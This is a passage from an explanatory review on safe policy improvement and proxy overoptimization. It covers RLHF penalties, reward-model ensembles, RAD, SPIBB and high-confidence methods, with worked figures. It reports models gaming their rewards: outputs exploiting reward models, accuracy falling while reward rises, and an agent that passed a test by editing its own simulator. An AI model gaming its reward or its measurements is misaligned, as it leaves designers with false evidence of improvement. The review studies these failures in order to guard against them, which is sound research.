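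Like the √χ² penalty, max-min training approximates the rule. The baseline always scores zero, so a perfect optimizer would never choose a policy with a negative worst case, but real optimizers did. Liu and colleagues ran the same five tasks with five random seeds each, using the value of r that gave the best worst-case return in each task. The table compares the max-min agents with agents trained under the √χ² penalty. The last two columns show gains over the baseline under the worst target, in standard deviations, and exclude anything the baseline never does.

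| Task | r | True reward: baseline | True reward: √χ² penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: √χ² penalty | Worst case: max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
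| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agents beat the baseline on the true reward in all five tasks, and their worst cases were much better in most tasks. But every worst case was negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that any of these agents is an improvement.

On the traffic task, the max-min agents were far from passing. They raised the proxy by 3.63 standard deviations, which would pass at r = 0.3 only if χ² were no more than about 14.5, but the worst case of −268 implies a χ² of about 80,000. The new policy could produce a χ² that large by spending 1% of its time on something that the baseline does once in 800 million steps. The true reward rose by 12.7 standard deviations, so the worst case was a very poor prediction of what happened.

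Part of the difficulty is estimating χ². Both methods train a classifier to tell the new policy's behaviour from the baseline's. Liu and colleagues found that in the original code for the √χ² penalty, the classifier's error in the traffic task stayed near 1.4, the level expected from guessing. Training the classifier for many more steps brought the error below 0.2, but it also raised the training time for the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37. With the better classifier, the pandemic agents trained with the √χ² penalty no longer did worse than the baseline (−11.1 instead of −12.8). In the traffic and tomato tasks, however, the true reward was lower than before.

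The classifier must also detect actions that the baseline never takes, because a correlation measured on the baseline's behaviour doesn't limit how bad those actions could be. In the tomato task, where the researchers could count them, such actions made up about 1 in 100,000 steps for the max-min agents and 25 in 100,000 for the agents trained with the √χ² penalty. If each could do 1,000 standard deviations of harm, the worst case would fall by 0.01 for the max-min agents and by 0.25 for the √χ² agents. The classifier found no such actions in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

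Only the agents trained on the worst weights for the proxy's features achieved certified improvements. Their worst-case gains with those features were +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task, but with the true reward's features they were −0.12 and −0.17.

They chose the r with the best worst-case return, which weakens the guarantee further because that return provides no evidence about the actual correlation between proxy and target. The procedure can also favour high values, because assuming a higher r usually makes the same policy look safer. The tomato agents trained at r = 0.4 had a worst-case return of −1.66 when evaluated under an assumed r of 0.1, but only −0.05 under an assumed r of 0.9.

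A designer could make either method enforce the rule, up to sampling error, by adding a final check. After training, the designer estimates the bound on fresh samples, using an independently supported value of r, and returns to the baseline unless the estimate is safely above zero. Every agent would have failed this check at the values of r in the table.

### How far a language model can move

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy. The baseline is the language model before RLHF, and the KL penalty discourages the trained model from departing from that baseline.

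When a model gives a single response to each prompt, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing visits. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to diverge once developers trained models over many turns or with tools. The choice between KL and χ² matters even for single responses. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the baseline, it counts as about 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000) in the average used for the KL penalty, but as roughly 1,000 in the average used for χ². A KL penalty can therefore allow responses that the baseline would almost never give, including nonsense. It also lacks the square root that makes an agent stay at the baseline, so it only encourages dominating improvement.

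The threshold from Theorem 1 can also show how hard a designer may safely select among a model's responses. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. If no scores tie, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), whatever the distribution of scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

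| Responses to choose from | Proxy gain | √χ² | Lowest correlation at which no target falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |

The correlation here is measured across the model's own responses to that prompt. Mild selection is safe even with a poor proxy, but as n increases, the proxy gain grows slowly while √χ² grows roughly with the square root of n. The worst target matches the proxy on ordinary responses and drops sharply on the few with the highest proxy scores, much as would happen with a reward model that someone has learned to fool.

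*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the same weakness by subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that is unusual for the model. If the penalty is large enough, the adjusted score never exceeds the true one, so an unusual response can't be chosen because of an inflated score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply a similar idea during training. Their reward model compresses each response into a representation that keeps mainly the information relevant to people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation, far from the baseline's responses, so the researchers penalize that distance. They also measure the share of responses that a statistical test marks as outliers, for instance at the 1% level, and suggest stopping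 training early if it rises.

Both methods encourage dominating improvement but do not guarantee it. They sensibly treat unusual responses as suspect, but neither compares the new policy with the baseline under a list of targets. They can still favor an ordinary-looking response that the reward model overrates.

### Ensembles of reward models

A designer can also train several reward models and treat each one as an admissible target. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores. The simplest is to average them, but a language model can still exploit the average if one reward model greatly overestimates a response. The second method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. The third and most cautious method uses the lowest score, which prevents exploitation as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate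 the response.

Taking the lowest score resembles the guard, but it can approve changes that the guard would reject. Suppose one reward model gives the baseline's response 5 and a new response 2, while another gives them 1 and 2. The lowest score rises from 1 to 2, so the new response wins, even though the first model scores it 3 points lower. Maxmin had the same problem when it ranked options by their values instead of their changes from the baseline.

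The result also depends on each reward model's zero point, and comparisons do not determine it. If every score from the second model were 10 points higher, the lowest score would fall from 5 to 2 and the new response would lose.

Subtracting the baseline's average score on the same prompt solves both problems. In the example, the new response then scores −3 and +1, so its lowest score is −3. The average of a policy's lowest scores can't exceed its average score from any one model, so if the lowest scores average zero or more, the policy does at least as well as the baseline on average under every model in the ensemble. Adopting the policy only if it passes this test, and otherwise keeping the baseline, approximates the rule for the targets in the ensemble, whereas taking the lowest raw score only encourages policies to satisfy it.

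Either way, the rule protects only against errors that the ensemble's members don't share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In the preference data, people chose slightly longer responses and slightly preferred copying. Training amplified both tendencies, and outputs became much longer than the responses people had preferred. In another case, outputs quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The members had all learned the same mistakes, so their scores for these outputs didn't diverge. Drawing on earlier research, the paper suggests that this happens because ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but are overconfident about examples far from their training data.

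Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining takes much more compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead uses a single shared network with several small output layers and takes the lowest of their scores. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later variants average the parameters of several reward models or give each member its own small set of adjustments to a shared model, but ensembles often still add to the compute needed to train or run the model.

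*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why shared errors are damaging. If the members' errors cancel out on average, a language model trained on the ensemble's average approaches the best achievable true reward as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many members. If the members share a bias, adding members instead brings the language model closer to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

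Using different models does not necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average of four models' judgments of whether its solutions were correct. The four models came from different developers, and one was the model in training. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Using the lowest judgment instead of the average might have helped, but only if at least one evaluator still gave the wrong solutions low scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns that different seeds or models don't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimization reaches.

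The ensemble that Liu and colleagues tested had little effect. They averaged five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The resulting language model scored 16.12 on the true reward, compared with 15.97 for the baseline and 16.32 for max-min training, although its proxy score was the highest of the three.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward wherever the value estimates in an ensemble, or a group of simulated human raters, disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that the proxy's errors are larger where there is more disagreement, which fails when the estimates or raters share the same mistakes. It therefore encourages dominating improvement but does not guarantee it.

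### Requiring better outcomes across the whole distribution of harm

The methods above compare averages, so they can miss rare but severe harm. Safe RLHF, a common approach to reducing harmful responses, has this weakness. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), is designed to make the new policy's costs lower than the baseline's in the sense of first-order dominance, so that the new policy is no more likely than the baseline to exceed any given cost.

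To compare the two policies, the method ranks the costs of each one's responses from lowest to highest and matches them rank by rank. At some ranks the new policy may be cheaper, and at others more expensive. Let I be the total improvement, averaged over all ranks, and W the total worsening. Dominance requires W = 0. The constraint in RAD is instead

I ≥ κ,

where κ is a number that the designer chooses. It places no limit on W. Suppose every response from the baseline has a cost of 20, while the new policy's responses cost 0 in 90% of cases and 1,000 in the other 10%. Then I = 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. But W = 0.1 × 980 = 98, and the average cost has risen from 20 to 100. RAD therefore merely encourages dominance.

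Chittepu and colleagues expect W to approach zero as training proceeds. In their main results, they report the difference I − W, which equals the fall in average cost when all ranks count equally. This difference can be large and positive even if the worst responses have become worse. Constraining W to be close to zero and including the improvement in the objective would be closer to the rule.

Training requires calculating how each update affects I. Chittepu and colleagues do this with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. They sample responses from both policies and represent each policy by a set of cost quantiles. Moving a unit of probability from a cost x under the new policy to a cost y under the baseline incurs a penalty of y − x if y is larger, and none otherwise. The best plan matches the quantiles in order, from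 lowest to highest, so its total penalty is exactly I. Finding this plan directly is slow, and its penalty doesn't change smoothly, so they add a term that favours spreading probability over many matches. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then solve the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. The solution shows how the total penalty changes with each quantile, and the training algorithm uses this to make responses more or less likely. The constraint's weight in the objective rises while I is below κ and falls once I is above it.

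The designer can also give some ranks more weight than others. For example, weighting only the top 10% of costs focuses training on the worst responses. Chittepu and colleagues tried seven weightings on a language model with 3 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. The cost model classed 55% of the baseline's responses as safe, and 93% of those from Safe RLHF. They also used GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The table's last two columns show how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's response to be less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's. The remaining comparisons were ties.

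| Weight on the ranked costs | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| Concentrated near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| Top 10% only | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |
| Wang distortion, from insurance pricing | 96% | 25% | 26% |

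All seven versions were much safer than the baseline, and the judge preferred them in 67–77% of HarmBench comparisons. Their advantage over Safe RLHF was smaller. Two versions produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, and several HarmBench differences were within the variation between seeds. Three versions, including the one that weights only the top 10%, were also less helpful than it according to the reward model.

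Even if RAD enforced dominance in cost, it would cover only part of the full rule. The cost is a proxy, learned from people's judgments about which responses are more harmful. Lower costs don't rule out harm that the cost model can't detect, such as plausible but wrong medical advice. The cost model also provided both the training signal and the scores in the first column of the table, so its errors would not show up there. The HarmBench results are better evidence because their judge was not used in training.

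The method also pools the costs from all prompts, so responses to medical questions could become more harmful while the overall distribution improves. Protecting every group of users would require a separate comparison for each. Helpfulness would also need its own constraint, because RAD maximizes it without requiring it to stay at the baseline's level.

### What developers report using

Of these methods, only the KL penalty is clearly in wide use. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the industry standard, and Miao and colleagues describe it as widely adopted and name ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as systems that rely on RLHF. The KL penalty is also one of the weaker versions of the guard. None of the papers on max-min training, ensembles or RAD reports that a leading developer uses the method for its main models, so it is unclear whether any did in 2026. The published tests also used much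 smaller models than commercial systems do. Liu and colleagues started from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and Chittepu and colleagues used one with 3 billion.

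## How the guard fails and how failure shows

A change that passes the guard is harmless only if the true target is on the list, the comparisons are accurate, and the baseline is worth protecting. These conditions can fail in six main ways.

| Cause | What the designer may notice | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true target is missing from the list | Listed targets hold up while something else gets worse | Restore the old state, add the target, test again |
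| Nobody measures an important feature | Often nothing until much later | Open-ended inspection and an untouched comparison group |
| The policy enters situations the baseline never visited | Actions or states with few or no records | Copy the baseline there |
| The baseline is harmful or getting worse | Listed targets are low, or fall while the agent changes nothing | Forecast the baseline and set a minimum level |
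| The agent influences the measurements | Only the measures within its reach improve | Independent measurement after deployment |
| Estimates are noisy | Gains shrink on fresh data | Confidence bounds and separate test data |

### Targets and features missing from the list

If the true target is not on the list of possible targets, a change that passes the guard can do as much harm as unrestricted optimization. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, if the list contained only increasing functions of x, the guard would allow the move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), and the loss of true utility would be the same as without a guard.

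In a more realistic case, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, trained treatment policies on the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. A policy that maximized survival alone had an estimated return of 97.7, compared with 64.8 for the clinicians, so a guard with estimated survival as its only target would have approved it. But the policy relied on treatments that clinicians rarely used. In 722 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy recommended them in 562 of those states, more than half the time in large doses.

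Satija and colleagues therefore added a second target, which penalizes any treatment that appears fewer than ten times in the training records for that state. They also required the new policy to do at least as well as the clinicians on both targets. When the policy maximized survival under this rule, its estimated return was 66.1, and the penalty fell from 13.6 to 13.4. It did much better when it maximized the sum of the two targets, with a return of 86.8 and a penalty of 2.5. These figures are estimates from old records, and no patient received the treatments.

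A designer can often discover a missing target when something not on the list gets worse, such as complaints or accidents. An unmeasured feature is harder to discover because every listed target leaves it out. Neth points out that using several proxies doesn't solve this, since the whole set can omit features that nobody can measure.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, suggest combining several proxies to make optimization safer. But as with ensembles of reward models, this doesn't remove the errors that the proxies share.

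People may sense that things are getting worse even if they can't measure the cause. Neth warns against relying on this, because the harm may be delayed or have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster. A comparison group that the agent never affects helps separate the causes. If both groups decline equally, the agent is probably not responsible. Asking experienced people to examine the results without a fixed checklist can reveal features nobody thought to list. Neither method detects harm that has not yet appeared, so gradual and reversible changes are safer.

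### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Evidence about a proxy comes from situations already seen. If the new policy reaches other situations, past correlation is no evidence of how the proxy and target will relate there. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns to recognize insects from nature photographs. It associates leafy backgrounds with insects, so it may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background.

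The designer can spot the warning sign before any harm occurs by checking how often the records contain each action that the new policy would take. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) turns this check into an algorithm called SPIBB, which needs the baseline policy and records of its behaviour.

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
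2. Mark every state-action pair that appears fewer than N times as uncertain.
3. For uncertain pairs, copy the baseline's probability of taking the action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Then update the estimates and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline takes action A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the records contain too few examples of C. The new policy also takes C 20% of the time, and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B looks better. If the baseline produced the records, the new policy takes an action in a state only if the baseline sometimes takes it there, which rules out the case in which the correlation bounds fail. The policy can still reach an uncommon state more often than the baseline did, through well-recorded actions.

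The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by at most

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)) − estimated gain.

Here V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In practice, the formula gives a useful guarantee only with an enormous amount of data. One test environment was a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, where γ is 0.95 and returns lie between 0 and 1. With N = 10 and δ = 5%, the formula allows a loss of about 181 before subtracting the estimated gain, so it guarantees nothing. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the formula to give the number of samples needed. For this grid, reducing the allowed loss to 0.1 would take about 33 million records for each pair that the policy doesn't copy. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*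 (2024) derives a bound that depends on the number of well-recorded pairs instead of the total numbers of states and actions.

SPIBB worked much better in experiments than the formula suggests. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each test and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average but fairly often learned disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in almost every setting, except when both the threshold and the dataset were very small. In random environments with a strong baseline, SPIBB was the only method that avoided serious losses in the worst runs. With a poor baseline and little data, however, it was too cautious, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better.

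In tests on a simulated helicopter, a neural-network version with a threshold of 8 or more beat the baseline even when averaged over only its worst 10% of runs. The ordinary method did worse than the baseline on average. Another variant, which can make uncertain actions less likely but never more likely, outperformed the original in most tests, although it has no guarantee.

Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small departures from the baseline for uncertain pairs, and reports better safety and better average performance. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for when the designer has to infer the baseline from its recorded actions. Satija and colleagues extend the soft version to several rewards, which makes theirs the closest of these methods to the guard. With high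 probability, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on any listed reward, up to a tolerance. In their tests on 100 random grids with pits, the method could keep its failure rate below the permitted 10%, while maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards often failed to do so.

More recent papers still accept such a tolerance, including *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Slightly harmful changes could therefore add up. These methods also take the rewards as given, so they address uncertainty about the environment but can't supply a missing target.

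### When the baseline is not worth protecting

If a hospital's standard practice harms patients, refusing to change it continues the harm. Safety proofs can hide this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that trains a language model and returns it only if it passes a safety test. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it found no solution, which is safe by definition in the proof. The developer may then go back to the original model, which could be more harmful than the rejected one. A designer should therefore hold the baseline to the same minimum standard as any replacement.

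If the baseline is deteriorating, the designer also has to choose which point in time to compare with. Suppose a bridge's condition is 10 and falls by 1 each year without repairs. A repair would lower it to 9.5 now, because the work causes some damage, and then keep it there. The repair fails the test when compared with today's condition, but passes when compared with next year's condition without the repair, which would be 9. The designer should compare forecasts with and without the change over the same period.

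But a falling baseline also makes the test easier to pass. After five years without repairs, the bridge would be at 5, so a plan that leaves it at 6 would pass, even though that is far below today's 10. A fixed minimum, such as 8, would reveal the problem. If the baseline also falls below the minimum, the inertia rule offers no acceptable option, and people have to decide which risk to take.

### When the agent affects the measurements

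An agent can pass a test by changing the measurements instead of improving the target. The agent in the electricity-grid example did this by editing its simulator, but ordinary recommendations can have a similar effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a system that recommends content and adjusts that content when users ask for more or less of something. Users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the designer's measure underestimates this drift.

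Across 100,000 random versions of the system, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, while another version would have scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple model strong evidence about real systems, but the model does show how a test on fixed data can fail when the system changes the people it serves. Maier and colleagues expect these effects to grow as AI systems become more influential.

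The guard may have failed in this way if results after deployment differ from the earlier tests, or if the measures the agent can influence improve while independent ones don't. The designer can keep some measurements out of the agent's reach, introduce the system gradually, and compare long-term users with people who have never used it. The guard should also test the effect on users' tastes as a separate target, since users may be satisfied only because the system has changed what they want.

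### Noise, repeated tests and the best of many candidates

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the guard by mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Picking the best of many candidates makes a mistake more likely even in a single step. If 100 policies are all as good as the baseline and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the one with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 standard errors better than the baseline on average. Its apparent gain will disappear on fresh data.

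Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, developed a method to limit this risk. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is then at most δ. It works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a single candidate, preferring the one with the best predicted performance among those that should pass the test.
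3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

The search can consider any number of policies because only one of them is evaluated on the test set. If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data and accepted either one that passed, its error rate could be as high as 2δ.

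The test uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would perform from runs that the old policy produced. This gives more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. If the candidate is twice as likely as the old policy to take each recorded action, a run of ten actions gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues note that the data needed can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

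Thomas and colleagues tested three kinds of confidence bound on a small grid, a standard task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and advertising data from a large company. The strictest bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs the most data. With this bound, the method first found an improvement in the car task with 900 runs, or 400 when cross-validation limited how far the search could depart from the initial policy. A bound based on resampling the data could guarantee improvements with as few as 50 runs, but only approximately. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the method made no errors on the grid or the advertising task, and its error rate in the car task was below 0.6%.

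The guarantee applies to the chosen minimum, which in these experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is too low, a policy can pass and still be worse than the initial one, so the designer should add a margin. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption fails.

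*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also proposes running the method repeatedly as new data arrive. It put the chance of at least one error in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this limit to kδ, capped at 100%. Twenty rounds at δ = 5% therefore have no overall guarantee. The 64% figure might be the right limit here too, but nobody had proved it when Thomas wrote the correction, because the rounds share training data and are not independent.

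A designer who wants an overall error rate of at most 5% across 20 rounds can allow 0.25% in each, whether or not the rounds are independent. With normally distributed estimates, certifying the same gain then requires almost three times as much data per round as allowing 5% in each.

Adding targets doesn't increase the risk the way adding candidates does. A single candidate that is worse under some target can pass only if that target's test makes a mistake, which happens with probability at most δ. The designer can therefore use a longer list of targets without making each test stricter, as long as the candidate has to pass every test.

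*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) generalizes the 2015 method, whose only constraint is better performance, to constraints the user chooses. It calls such algorithms Seldonian. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate an existing policy that someone else trained.

Chittepu and colleagues apply the approach to language models. They train a model to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then test its average harm score on separate prompts. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, no unsafe model passed. This is barely enough evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, since 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the responses less harmful than those from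 ordinary Safe RLHF in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee covers only harm that the learned cost model can detect, and it assumes that users' prompts don't change after training.

### Why heavy-tailed errors are dangerous

You can't predict the effect of strong optimization from the size of a proxy's typical error. Suppose the goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. An option that scores 10 on this proxy has an expected goal value of 5. Another proxy is exactly right 99% of the time and reads 10 too high the other 1%. Its error has almost the same standard deviation, but an option that scores 10 has an expected goal value of about 0, because the score almost certainly comes from the 10-point error.

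El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this effect by selecting only the options with the highest proxy scores and making the selection progressively stricter. Their results depend on the tail of the error, which is how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. Under a power law, the probability falls slowly enough for enormous errors to matter. In the first three rows of the table, the error is independent of the goal.

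| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection becomes stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy slowly fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| No lower limit | Heavier tail where the goal is worse | Can fall without limit |

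In the third row, optimization ends up leaving the goal at its original average, because the highest scores consist almost entirely of error and an independent error carries no information about the goal. The last row is worse because extreme scores select the options with the largest errors, which are the bad ones. This can happen even if the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal.

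El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting less than a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the options can do harm, where r is the correlation between proxy and goal. By this threshold, a designer can safely narrow the options only to about the top half when r is 0.9, and to the top 14% when r is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require an r of 0.99995.

An error with a thinner tail can do more harm than one with a heavier tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where errors tend to be larger when the goal is lower. Raising the proxy threshold tenfold divides the average goal by about 100 under one heavy-tailed error, and by about 10,000 under another with a thinner tail. The designer therefore needs to know how the error relates to the goal as well as how large it can be.

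Such errors are a problem for the guard mainly because they are hard to see in a sample. Suppose 1% of options have a proxy score of 10 and a goal value of −5. For the others, the two are equal and follow a standard normal distribution. The baseline picks options at random. If the agent instead picked only from the top 1% by proxy score, the average goal value would fall from about 0 to −5.

The true correlation here is about 0.32. At that level, the condition based on the methods of Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. requires a proxy gain of 9.4 standard deviations. The actual gain is 7.0, so the guard correctly rejects the change. But a random sample of 100 options has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad ones. The correlation in such a sample is exactly 1, so a designer who trusts it will approve the change.

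### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that no one can know beforehand how far a proxy can safely be optimized. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are limited. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, which nobody can fully express in mathematics. Whether further optimization helps or harms depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. The researchers conclude that developers can't know this tail because they can't write down the goal. They consider harm the plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimization, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

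People can often measure an outcome without a formula for everything they value, as the CAST investigators did when they counted deaths, so an unwritten goal does not by itself make the tail unknowable. But measurement provides little information about rare disasters. A thousand trials without one can rule out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For rare and severe errors, the argument that the tail is unknowable is therefore right in practice. It also complicates the proposed remedy, because choosing a safety margin requires some idea of where the breaking point is.

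The guard doesn't always need that information. In Neth's example, if the list contains every target that increases with x and y, the agent can't lower either feature, so there is no breaking point to find. This assumes that x and y are the only features that matter and that the agent can measure both.

Lists that depend on a number are more vulnerable, because the designer has to choose the largest plausible angle between proxy and target, or the lowest plausible correlation, and these numbers depend on the same unknown errors. The argument casts doubt on the chosen number but not on the rule itself, since a cautious enough number would still give a valid guarantee. If an important feature is missing from every listed target, however, no choice of number fixes the problem. Maier and colleagues warn that the gap can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves unconstrained, and the same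 is true of any dimension that the list leaves unconstrained.

A designer who knows only that the correlation is positive could assume a value close to zero. The guard would then allow only changes that shift behaviour almost exactly in the proxy's direction, and an agent might find none that are useful.

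## What the caution costs, and how to reduce the cost

Under the guard, an agent refuses some good changes, its results depend on where it starts, and testing each change takes data, computing power and often people's time. A designer can reduce all three drawbacks, but usually has to accept a weaker guarantee.

### The same rule from different starting points

In Neth's example, where 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, suppose that the world starts at (1, 4.1). The sum is then 2 + 17.15 = 19.15, and the state is worth 5.1 if the target is x + y. If neither feature may fall, the agent does best by using the remaining 0.85 to raise x, since raising y by the same amount would add much more to the sum. It ends at about (1.51, 4.1), worth 5.61. The optimum at (3.32, 3.32) is worth 6.64, so the agent makes only a third of the possible gain. It still does better than an unrestricted agent that maximizes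 x, which would end at (4.25, 0), worth 4.25.

| Start | Value at the start | Best value the guard allows | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 | all |
| (1, 4.1) | 5.1 | 5.61 | 33% |
| (4, 2) | 6 | 6 | none |

Although (3, 3) and (4, 2) are worth the same, the results differ because only (3, 3) leaves some of the budget unused and lies below the optimum in both features.

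Moving from (1, 4.1) to the optimum adds 2.32 to x and subtracts 0.78 from y. If w is the share of the total weight that a target gives to x, the move does no harm when 2.32w ≥ 0.78(1 − w), or w is at least about 25%. The guard therefore blocks the move only because some possible targets give x less than about a quarter of the weight. If the designer can rule those targets out, blocking the move gives up an improvement without preventing any harm.

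The order of the changes matters too. Once the agent has moved to (1.51, 4.1), moving on to the optimum adds only 1.81 to x for the same loss of y, and the threshold rises to 30%. If the designer knows that w is at least 27%, the guard would allow a move to the optimum from the start but block it after the smaller improvement. Like the agent that refuses B and so never reaches A+, this agent loses by judging one step at a time. Comparing the available changes before accepting any of them helps.

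### Why most changes fail but many useful ones pass

The more the admissible targets disagree, the fewer changes improve all of them. If a random change is equally likely to help or harm each of ten independent targets, it helps all ten with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. With 20 targets, the probability is about one in a million.

The angle test gives similar results. If the target may be up to 60° from the proxy, a change must be within 30° of the proxy to pass. The chance that a random direction passes is 16.7% in two dimensions, 6.7% in three and about 0.03% in ten.

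The guard is more useful than these figures suggest, because optimizers don't choose directions at random. Karwowski and colleagues showed that steepest ascent follows the proxy's direction until it meets a boundary, such as an exhausted budget. Even then, if the target is known to lie within 60° of the proxy, the path can turn by up to 30° before a step fails the guard's test.

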